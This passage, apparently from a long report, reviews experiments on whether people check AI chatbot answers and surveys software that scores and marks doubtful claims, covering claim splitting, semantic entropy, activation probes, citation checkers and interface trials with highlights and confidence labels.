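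Making checking harder had a less clear effect. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). But among people who rejected the advice, those with the time limit more often failed to find the right answer.

The cost-benefit account of checking has held up, provided that the benefit is the one a person perceives. Using the search button took all of Yazan and colleagues' participants one click, yet about two-fifths used ordinary web pages every time and a third never did. Someone who trusts the chatbot sees little to gain from that click. Providers can therefore make checking easier and still reach mainly the people who were already inclined to check.

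Skipping a check to save effort becomes a fault when the user suspects an error, the check is easy and the possible loss is large. The fault is worse when the loss would fall on somebody else, because the person saving the effort isn't the one taking the risk.

### Checking without the knowledge to judge

A reward doesn't help people who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this, a randomised trial. It measured how well people did with an AI's help on medical questions, the kind for which they are most often told to be careful. The trial had no planted errors and did not count checks.

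Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations, name the conditions they might have, and choose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. The others each used one of three AI models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.

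When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing what to do than the group without a chatbot, and that group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

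Some of the failures began with incomplete questions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the information the model needed, and users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people who could not see each other's answers described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

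People also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. A model mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything users listed had come from the chatbot, Iizuka's formula for filtering implies that they judged each suggestion correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

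Blaming such a user for failing to judge the medical claims herself would make little sense. The trial also tested how well people decide what care to seek. Across all groups, they chose the right level of care only 43.0% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was. This weakens the usual reply that she should have asked a doctor. A rule that users must seek professional help when the stakes are high assumes that they can recognise high stakes, and a layperson with a dangerous headache may not.

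The three models are now old, and current ones would probably give better advice and ask better questions. More medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem, since the models already had most of what they needed for these scenarios. Providers could do more by designing systems that ask about missing symptoms, because users can't be expected to know which details a diagnosis depends on.

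Knowledge of AI helped a little in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. They asked participants how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "prompt". People who knew the terms better did not check more often, but they were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Teaching people these terms might not produce the same benefit, because those who already know them probably differ in other ways.

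### How far paid participants stand in for real users

Participants in these experiments had little or nothing at stake. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 whatever they answered, and Yazan and colleagues added only 10 pence a question to an hourly rate. A parent asking about her own child's dose of medicine has far more reason to check, so the experiments probably understate checking when the stakes are high. Bean and colleagues' participants were acting. A person with a real headache can describe it better than someone who has only read about one, and may be frightened enough to phone a doctor.

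Other features of the experiments encourage checking. Yazan and colleagues put a search button under every answer and asked participants to install an extension that recorded their browsing, which almost certainly suggested that they were expected to browse. Most people who began the survey left after reading about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. The chatbots in most of these experiments were also wrong about half the time, so anyone who caught an error had good reason to look for more. A user of Google's summaries, by contrast, may read many good ones before seeing a bad one.

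The setting alone can greatly change how often people check. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT over a video call. These participants opened sources in 63.8% of the cases where the chatbot supplied any, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. They had often asked for the sources themselves, which explains part of the gap, but being watched by a researcher probably explains some of it too. Pew's participants, who were browsing as usual, clicked a link inside an AI summary on about 1% of visits.

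The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often people check in daily life. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more dependable, since the artificial setting affects both groups. For example, Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong advice about 80% of the time both in a supervised laboratory and online, and that money and feedback lowered the online rate. It is uncertain how much further a real loss would lower it. A $1,000 tax penalty is a much stronger incentive than 20 cents, but it may arrive a year after the answer that caused it, too late to prompt a check.

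## How software picks out the claims that need a check

In the experiments, people often accepted wrong answers because nothing on the page showed them where to look. Claim marking tries to show them. Software breaks an answer into separate claims, estimates how likely each one is to be wrong, and picks out a few for the user to check, though it can make mistakes at each step.

### Splitting an answer into claims

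A single score doesn't help much when a sentence is half right. The Artemis II sentence is right about the crew but wrong about the orbit, so software has to separate the two claims before it can mark the one about the orbit.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that uses a language model to pick out checkable claims sentence by sentence. It first drops sentences that contain nothing a person could verify. It then looks for ambiguous wording. For example, a checker can't verify "They will update the policy next year" unless the surrounding text shows who "they" are and which policy is meant. Claimify rewrites an ambiguous sentence if the context makes its meaning clear and leaves it out otherwise. Finally, it divides what remains into claims and puts any context it has inferred in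 brackets.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. In one published example, a guest called John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. Careless splitting would reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If a checker then found that Smith opposes rules for healthcare, it could mark the claim as false although the original sentence was right. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to reword each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the document.

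Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The original text supported 99% of the claims Claimify produced. But when they restored all the missing context and checked each claim again, the verdict changed for about 12%. Claimify also missed about 12% of the checkable details in the sentences they examined. A missed detail is never scored, so it can't be marked for checking, however good the next step is.

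### Measuring a detector

Precision is the share of marked claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the software marks. Suppose an answer makes 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and the software marks 20 claims, including 8 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. A user who checks only the marked claims checks 20 claims instead of 100, but two of the errors are not among them.

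*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared a detector's marks with human judgements on 6,921 claims. The detector marked 2,584 claims, of which people had judged 1,035 unsupported, so its precision was 40%. It marked 86% of all the unsupported claims (its recall), and only about 4% of the claims it left unmarked were unsupported.

Precision also depends on how often the answers are wrong. This detector marked 27% of the claims that people considered sound. If it worked equally well on answers in which only 2% of claims were wrong, its precision would fall to about 6%, because nearly all the claims would be correct. As models improve, therefore, a larger share of the claims that an unchanged detector marks will be false alarms.

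A detector is well calibrated if the chances of error it gives match how often claims turn out to be wrong. For example, about 10 of every 100 claims to which it gives a 10% chance of error should be wrong. A badly calibrated detector can still rank claims well, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows which day was warmest. A user can decide which claim to check first from the ranking alone, but she needs a calibrated number to decide whether that check is worth a dollar of her time.

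Researchers usually report how well a detector ranks claims as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong claim a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Repeating the question

Software can score an answer by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described an influential version, semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024. It groups the answers that mean the same thing, even if the wording differs. If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the groups. When ten answers all date a film to 2023, the entropy is 0. When five give 2023, three give 2024 and two give 2022, it is about 1.03, a sign that the model may be guessing.

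Each claim in a long answer needs its own score. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and other factual texts. They then generated ten more answers to each prompt and measured how far those answers supported each claim in the original. The best scoring methods had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80. Most were at best moderately calibrated.

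Ranking alone was still useful. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were right. When the researchers kept only the more consistent half, about 90% were right. The discarded half therefore contained about four-fifths of the errors, but also more than a third of the correct claims. Marking the less consistent claims instead of deleting them would keep those correct claims on the page.

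The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors that had the same meaning in all 15 repeated answers. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the constant ones, so the method may catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

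A second model can help pick out the claims that need a check. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. But models can also share an error, as they did on Kelly and colleagues' spatial puzzle.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers for each small piece of text. These numbers carry some information about whether the text is right, and a small program can learn to detect it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such detectors on about 25,000 answers, after another AI model had searched the web and labelled the names, dates and citations in them as supported or not. The detector scores each piece of text as it appears, without asking the model the question again.

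On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the detector's AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine items, it caught 72% of the invented ones. It did about as well on medical questions of a kind absent from its training data.

A detector trained on invented names and dates typically misses false connections between real things. If an answer falsely says that Artemis II orbits the Moon, the detector could easily miss the error because Artemis II and the Moon both exist. The training labels were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly rejected 16% of the unaltered items.

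These detectors take very little computation to run. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes one that adds less than 0.5% to the time a model takes to write each piece of text. The company has released versions for 29 open models. The detector's average AUC on six sets of answers was 0.80, but the results ranged from 0.60 to 0.97, so a provider would have to test it on the kinds of questions its own users ask. The report's tests also scored whole answers, which is easier than finding the faulty claim within an answer.

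### Comparing a claim with its source

When an answer has links, software can do the check that users rarely do. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) starts by testing whether the link opens and whether the page is on the right subject. It is harder to test whether the page supports the claim. In an example from *SEVA* (2026), the claim is that a study had 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source gives 500 volunteers from 8. The software accepts the first figure, rejects the second and suggests changing 12 to 8.

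Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight AI models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with planted errors. One claim described a Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as infinite. The models caught about 86% of the subtlest errors and nearly all of the crudest. They also wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the sources supported. At those rates, a model checking an answer with 20 claims, nearly all of them sound, would wrongly flag roughly four to nine.

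Checkers have similar trouble with real medical text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that only 45% to 51% of the claims its checkers rejected were real errors. Most rejections involved wording that changed a threshold or the range of patients a rule covered, and judging such changes takes careful reading.

A false alarm wastes a few minutes, but a missed error can do much more harm, and the error most likely to be missed is a real figure from the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested an AI checker on papers written by AI research agents. People had found 53 claims they could not trace to the proper source. The checker accepted 19 of them, and in all 19 the problem was a wrong source. The Oscars end time, which Xu and colleagues' audit counted as supported, was a mistake of this kind. *Large Language Models Hallucination*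 (2025) points out that a checker relying on an outdated page may also miss an error or flag a correct statement.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. It graded the replies with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A 90% estimate scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

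Someone who guessed among the four options and always gave 25% as their confidence would score 0.1875, where lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute for each question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Small models can be useless for picking out the claims that need a check. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

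Stated confidence can still help with ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, then attempt 87 of them. Its estimates ranked the problems with an AUC of 0.71. But in Bouchard and colleagues' tests on ordinary facts, a model's stated confidence ranked claims less well than repeating the question did.

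### The 20-claim answer with marks

The answer in the earlier example had 20 claims, each 2% likely to be wrong, so it would contain 0.4 errors on average. A three-minute check cost $1 and caught 90% of errors. Suppose the software marks three claims that contain 75% of the expected errors. Each marked claim is then 10% likely to be wrong, and each of the other 17 about 0.6% likely.

Checking only the marked claims takes 9 minutes and catches 67.5% of the errors, while checking every claim takes 60 minutes and catches 90%. Checking three claims chosen at random would catch 13.5%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) argues more generally that random spot checks reveal least about a long text that is mostly right but contains a few errors, such as a good AI answer.

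If the same three marks held only 40% of the expected errors, the user would spend the same 9 minutes and catch about half as many:

| | No marks | Marks hold 75% of errors | Marks hold 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a marked claim is wrong | – | 10% | 5.3% |
| Chance that an unmarked claim is wrong | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Loss above which checking a marked claim pays | – | $11 | $21 |
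| Loss above which checking an unmarked claim pays | $56 | $189 | $79 |
| Errors caught by checking the marked claims | – | 67.5% | 36% |

Suppose the software leaves a claim about a $150 hotel deposit unmarked. The user can reasonably skip checking it if the software has the higher recall, meaning that it marks a larger share of the wrong claims, but she should check it if the software has the lower recall. She sees three marks on the screen either way, so she can't tell whether to check the claim unless somebody tells her the recall.

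The example also assumes a modest value for her time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put average hourly earnings in the American private sector at $38.00 in October 2026. At that wage a check costs $1.90. With the better marks, it is worth making when an error would lose her more than about $21 on a marked claim or $359 on an unmarked one.

The best published detectors can reach about 75% recall. At the setting that caught 72% of invented items, Obeso and colleagues' detector would mark about two items in a 20-item answer with this error rate, and about one mark in eight would be on a real error. That assumes the detector works as well on a model that makes fewer mistakes, which is uncertain. Most marks in the example are also false alarms, with nine in ten on correct claims. Checking the marked claims is still worthwhile when the stakes are high enough, provided that users keep taking the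 marks seriously after many false alarms.

### Ranking claims by what depends on them

The claim most likely to be wrong is not always the one most worth checking, because the value of a check also depends on the loss. In the travel plan from the earlier example, four of the 20 claims might look like this:

| Claim | Marked? | Loss if wrong | Average saving from a $1 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant's closing time | Yes | $10 | $0.90 |
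| The time of the last train back | Yes | $120 | $10.80 |
| The visa rule | No | $1,000 | $5.29 |
| The price of a museum ticket | No | $5 | $0.03 |

The traveller should check the visa rule and can skip the restaurant. A system that marks only the claims most likely to be wrong would lead her to do the opposite, because it marks the restaurant and not the visa rule.

Software can estimate part of the loss from a wrong answer. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes a checker for legal chatbots in which a language model grades each error from 1 to 5 for severity, and the checker keeps only those graded 4 or higher. The grade depends on the conversation, which may not include the user's plans. A court deadline that is wrong by a day hardly matters to a student writing an essay, but it could lead a tenant to lose her home. A system could also treat doses, deadlines and legal requirements as serious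 by default, consider whether the user could undo a mistake, or ask whether the user is about to act on the answer.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends that harm, reversibility and cost affect what the system does about a claim, but not whether it counts the claim as supported. A quick screen can cover every claim, with more demanding checks kept for a few. If the system also showed the user its judgements of stakes and support separately, she could correct its guess about her stakes and still use its estimate of how likely an error is.

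### What a provider owes once it can compute the scores

Cost is no longer a good reason for a provider not to score claims. Reading a model's internal activity to score them barely slows it. In Leung and colleagues' test, the models did about equally well at judging whether a source supported a claim, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much to run as the cheapest. Repeating the question is the expensive method, because the model has to write another answer each time.

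Suppose a provider's software gives one claim a 10% chance of error and another 0.6%, and the provider prints both in the same tone above a general notice. The provider has then withheld a number that the user needs for the checking rule and can't work out herself. This strengthens the earlier argument about fairness, because the provider knows that a particular sentence is doubtful, as well as how often the system is wrong on average.

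The provider should repair what it can before passing the work to users. The cardiology system compared its draft answers with the medical guidelines and rewrote the claims that failed. An audit found 284 real errors in the first drafts, and only 32 final answers, 1.7% of the total, still contained one. That approach needs a trustworthy text to compare with. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that steering the model with the internal signals that revealed its errors did not correct them. Without a source, the provider can mark a doubtful claim or withhold it. Obeso and colleagues estimated that withholding enough claims to cut errors meaningfully would also lose about half of the correct answers.

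A duty to mark doubtful claims should depend on how well the detector works for that kind of question, because one with an AUC of 0.60 would mostly waste people's time. Lawyers might also prefer that a company never compute the scores, because it would find it hard to convince a court that it had taken care if its own software had rated a harmful claim as doubtful. Courts could remove the advantage of not having a score by asking what a careful provider would have computed. Detectors that anyone can download would give a claimant the kind of evidence that Mark Walters lacked in Georgia.

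When software marks some claims, users may also assume that the unmarked ones have passed a test. A provider that shows marks should therefore tell users what share of errors the marks catch, measured separately for subjects such as medicine and tax and again for each new model. A user who knew that the marks catch about 40% of errors in tax answers would have reason to look up an unmarked $100 penalty. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would not give her that reason.

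## Trials of interfaces that mark claims for checking

The savings calculated for the 20-claim answer depend on the user checking the marked claims and judging them well. Researchers have tested several kinds of marks on people. In one trial, marks doubled the share of people who avoided an error, and in another, a display made people check less.

### Marks that prompted a second look

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, report the clearest success. They asked 120 Americans three questions, each comparing two cars by the ratio of cargo space to length, and gave them a search tool built on GPT-3, an early language model. The tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less while writing. One group saw only the red marks, another also saw the remaining measurements in green, and a third saw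 plain text. The last question was a trap, because the tool's first answer was likely to contain a wrong measurement, which was marked in red for the two groups that saw marks.

On the trap question, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks. The groups did about equally well on the easy questions. The marks worked by prompting people to ask again. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for the whole comparison in one query and got a wrong answer, and only 2 of them asked a useful follow-up question. Among the people who saw marks, 31 asked in the same way, and 15 of them asked a useful follow-up question.

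Asking the same tool again isn't a check in the sense used here, and it helped mainly because of how the researchers had planted the error. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first on that question, so a second query was likely to return the right figure. An assistant that has learned a wrong figure may repeat it. The trial shows that a red mark can make people stop and look again, but the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

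Marks may also restore only part of the accuracy people lose by switching from search to AI. In an earlier experiment by the same team, which had no marks, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine got a similar trap question right, compared with 47% of those using an AI tool. The AI users took about 1.6 minutes per question and the search users about 3.4. The two experiments used different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

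### Rejecting right answers too

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlighting on 400 Americans. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. One group saw improbable words highlighted in red or pink. Another saw a sentence after each piece of advice reminding them to verify it, and a third got the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from a participant's first answer:

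| What came with the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% |
| A reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Improbable words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed by 18 percentage points. It also reduced the share of right advice they followed by 14 points, though the second drop could be due to chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw highlights spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. The highlights seem to have made them distrust the answer in general, though the highlights were meant to separate its weak parts from its strong ones.

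This reaction does more harm as AI improves. If people respond to highlights at the rates in the table, and 50 of 100 pieces of advice are wrong, the highlights stop people from following 9 wrong ones and make them reject 7 right ones. If only 2 are wrong, the highlights prevent less than one mistake and make people reject about 14 right answers. A good detector would mark less of the advice when more of it was right, so the harm should be smaller than this, but only if people notice the marks have become rarer.

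The reminder was the only aid that clearly helped people tell right advice from wrong, and only on the logic questions. This seems to conflict with Knor and colleagues' finding that notices don't make people more likely to verify. But Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder could only make them think harder about a puzzle they could solve by reasoning. Participants also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed reminder would keep working over months of use.

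### Displays that lowered checking

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded whether people checked AI responses when they could. Their 192 participants were American adults, nearly all with university degrees. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of an AI response to each, and four of the responses were wrong. Participants could check a response by opening its links or using a Google search panel beside it.

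All four groups of 48 read the same text, but the information they saw about its uncertainty varied. One group saw only the text, and another also saw a single score for the whole response. A third saw each word shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned it. The fourth saw a diagram that divided the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.

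| What the display showed | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no scores, and ran a search on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the response without leaving the page, because they could see which argument had a poor score, decide how much it mattered, and feel that they had done the checking. But the scores came from an AI model judging its own arguments, and models often score wrong answers highly, so reading the scores is closer to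 asking the AI whether it is sure than to consulting evidence.

A more favorable interpretation also fits the search records. People with the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group without scores showed no clear difference. The diagram may therefore have mainly removed searches that would have confirmed a correct answer. If so, it saved people some effort while their accuracy stayed about the same. But it did not help them catch more errors, which is the purpose of showing uncertainty.

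Shading the words, by contrast, raised agreement by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, and didn't significantly change how often people checked. Most words in a response carry little or no shading, and readers may have found that reassuring. Some participants used the shading to decide what to verify, while others complained of "visual noise".

No display significantly changed accuracy, partly because the questions were hard even for people who looked things up. One participant who reported searching carefully and being very confident in the results got only half the answers right. The researchers also showed the scores as current systems produce them, without correction, so better-calibrated scores might have had more effect.

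### What people take confidence to mean

A confidence rating can also reduce checking because users misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight regular AI users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that rated its confidence in its answers about a medicine. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. One young woman took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads a rating this way will check least when the AI reports high confidence, even if its answer is wrong.

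Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a high or low confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble with the same rating, source icons, or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

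The indicators made little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 on average, and of those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so many people evidently couldn't tell them apart. Plain labels and source icons earned slightly more trust than percentages. Medical answers got lower ratings for accuracy and trust than gardening answers, whichever indicator they had.

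After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. This is not very surprising, since participants no longer needed an estimate. The small effect before that matters more, because that is when users decide whether to check. Trust fell most when an answer shown with high confidence turned out to be wrong, which gives providers a commercial reason to avoid inflated ratings. The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so it can't show whether any indicator would lead people to open a source.

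### Helping people choose where to look

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, compared plain text with three kinds of marks on AI answers based on invented documents. The simplest showed where an error was likely, the next also showed what type of error it might be, and the third added a written explanation. Twelve people answered quiz questions about the AI answers, over 960 trials in total. Marks improved accuracy, most of all when they showed the type of error. Explanations brought no further gain, but participants ranked the more detailed displays as more useful. A provider that chose its design by asking users what they liked could therefore give them more to read without helping them catch more errors.

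People need the most help finding doubtful claims on subjects they don't know. Mei, Liu and colleagues (*U-Lens*, 2026) first asked 12 people to pick out doubtful passages in long, unmarked AI answers. Participants were suspicious of very precise details, and one noticed that something observed in 1054 was described as "first detected" in 1968. On unfamiliar subjects, however, they often doubted the whole text and didn't know where to start checking.

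U-Lens ranks the passages most in need of a check, explains the doubt about each one, and offers ways to respond. Mei and colleagues tried it with 18 people who could check only a limited amount. Compared with ordinary confidence cues, it helped them check more efficiently and choose better targets, and they found the work less demanding. This trial resembles the checking rule more closely than the others do, because participants had to decide which claims deserved their limited time. But it compared U-Lens with another set of cues, so it doesn't show how much better U-Lens is than an unmarked answer.

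### Putting the evidence beside the claim

A user who knows which claim to check still has to find the evidence. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened the links beside an answer. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred displays that quoted the relevant passage, because these saved them from searching a whole page.

Showing evidence beside an answer doesn't ensure that people read the evidence critically. For *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) first watched five graduate students question a chatbot about food and disease. Tables beside each answer showed the facts that the system had retrieved from a database. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors and warned the students that there might be some. The students typically read the answer first and then looked for entries that supported it. One skipped the tables when an answer matched their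 expectations, and another accepted answers that "looked generic enough". Looking only for support is a weak check, because a table can contain both an entry that agrees with the answer and one that contradicts it.

Lee and colleagues designed VArify to reverse this order. It shows a summary of the retrieved evidence first, and reveals the answer only after the user ticks a box confirming that she has reviewed the summary. She can also trace a fact to its source sentence in a scientific paper. Six food scientists tried it. One doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. She traced the claim to its source and found that researchers had injected curcumin into the berries as an experimental treatment, which the database had recorded as a natural ingredient.

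The scientist made that check because the claim looked improbable to somebody who knew about food. Most chatbot users would not have suspected it. Two of the six sometimes overlooked the box, and one found the delayed answer confusing. An AI writes the opening summary, so it can leave out the evidence that matters. The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers don't claim that VArify improves checking.

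*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes a simpler display that presents the most useful sentences first and lets readers stop when they have seen enough. This would suit Friedman's argument that checking should end once the evidence is good enough, but only if readers can tell when it is. The researchers tested the display on five people with a background in computer science, too few to settle whether the public can do this.

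### What assistants offer now

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all attach citations or links to their answers. Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents that the user uploads, also opens the cited passage beside the answer. The reader doesn't have to search a long page for the passage, but still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

In 2023 Google added a double-check button to its chatbot, then called Bard. When pressed, it searched the web for statements in the answer. It coloured a statement green if it found similar content, and orange if it found content that seemed to differ or nothing relevant. Other text stayed uncoloured, for instance because it made no factual claim or there was too little information to assess it.

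The button did the searching, but only for people who had already decided an answer was worth checking. Links depend on the same decision, and Pew's records and Yazan and colleagues' experiment showed that many people seldom make it. A provider could reach people who seldom check by running the search automatically on every answer, or at least on every medical or legal one.

A green mark also shows only that something similar appears on the web. Yazan and colleagues took their planted errors from misleading search results, so this kind of tool might well have coloured some of them green. The mark would be better evidence if the search covered only suitable sources, such as a health service's pages for a question about a medicine dose.

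### Whether people take unmarked claims as safe

The main objection to claim marking is that a user who sees three of an answer's 20 claims marked may conclude that the other 17 have passed a test. The shaded words in Villavicencio and colleagues' trial may have had this effect, since they made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Kamei and colleagues reversed some of the marks in an exploratory part of their study, and people were less accurate when the marks were unreliable. That suggests people follow marks, though reversing marks is a harsher test than using a detector that misses a few errors.

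Spatharioti and colleagues' trial doesn't answer the objection, because its design ensured that the likely error appeared in red. People who saw green marks as well as red did no worse than those who saw only red, but the trial didn't test what people do when an error is green or has no colour.

People may still use their own judgement when software marks claims for them. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a trial in which 22 people read data-based articles with software that picked out claims to investigate. Of the 161 claims they chose, the software had detected 88 and the readers added the other 73 themselves. However, these readers had come to a session about fact-checking and spent an average of 24 minutes on it. Someone quickly reading a chatbot's answer is less likely to add claims of her own.

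A stronger reply is that most people check very little without marks. In the 20-claim answer, a user catches 4.5% of the errors on average for each claim she checks at random. If the three marked claims hold 75% of the errors, checking them catches 67.5%, as many as checking 15 claims at random. Even if she ignored everything unmarked, she would catch fewer errors than before only if she used to check more than 15 claims. If the marks hold only 40% of the errors, that threshold falls to 8 claims. By this count, false reassurance is mainly a danger to people who check thoroughly, such as a lawyer going through a brief.

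The calculation understates the danger in one respect, because people don't choose which claims to check at random. If the traveller in the earlier example skips the visa rule because it has no mark, she misses a worthwhile check she might otherwise have made, and missing a check on a medicine could be far worse. Displays should therefore prompt users to confirm high-stakes claims even when the detector finds nothing wrong with them.

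Better displays could also avoid suggesting that unmarked text is safe. Google's button distinguished, in principle, between statements it had matched and statements it had not assessed. A ranked list such as U-Lens's has no sharp line between marked and unmarked claims, so users can work down it until the next check is no longer worth the time. Neither design helps users notice what the answer leaves out. Lee and colleagues point out that if a fact is missing from the retrieved evidence and the user doesn't know it either, nothing on the screen can alert her.

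### What a good trial would measure

The most useful single measure is the number of errors people catch per hour of checking. In the 20-claim example, checking the three marked claims takes nine minutes and catches 0.27 errors on average, or 1.8 an hour. Checking all 20 takes an hour and catches 0.36. But someone who checked only one marked claim would catch errors at the same rate as someone who checked all three, and would miss more of them. A trial should therefore also count the errors people accept and the correct claims they reject, and give more weight to errors that would do more harm.

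*EvidenceLens* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers to financial questions, proposes a suitable set of comparisons. One group would see only the answer, another the answer with citations, a third a list of the answer's separate claims, and the last the full display, so researchers could tell which feature produced a gain. They would record the share of unsupported claims that people caught, false alarms, time, and how well people's trust matched the quality of the answers. Such trials could also use a safeguard from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), in which participants who judged a solution wrong also had to identify the faulty step, so a lucky guess didn't count as catching the error.

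The trial would also need a realistic error rate. Marks that help when half the answers are wrong may become annoying when nearly all are right, and people may learn to ignore them after a few weeks. If 2% of claims are wrong, a participant who reads 20 answers of 20 claims each will meet only about eight errors. A half-hour session is too short to reproduce that experience.

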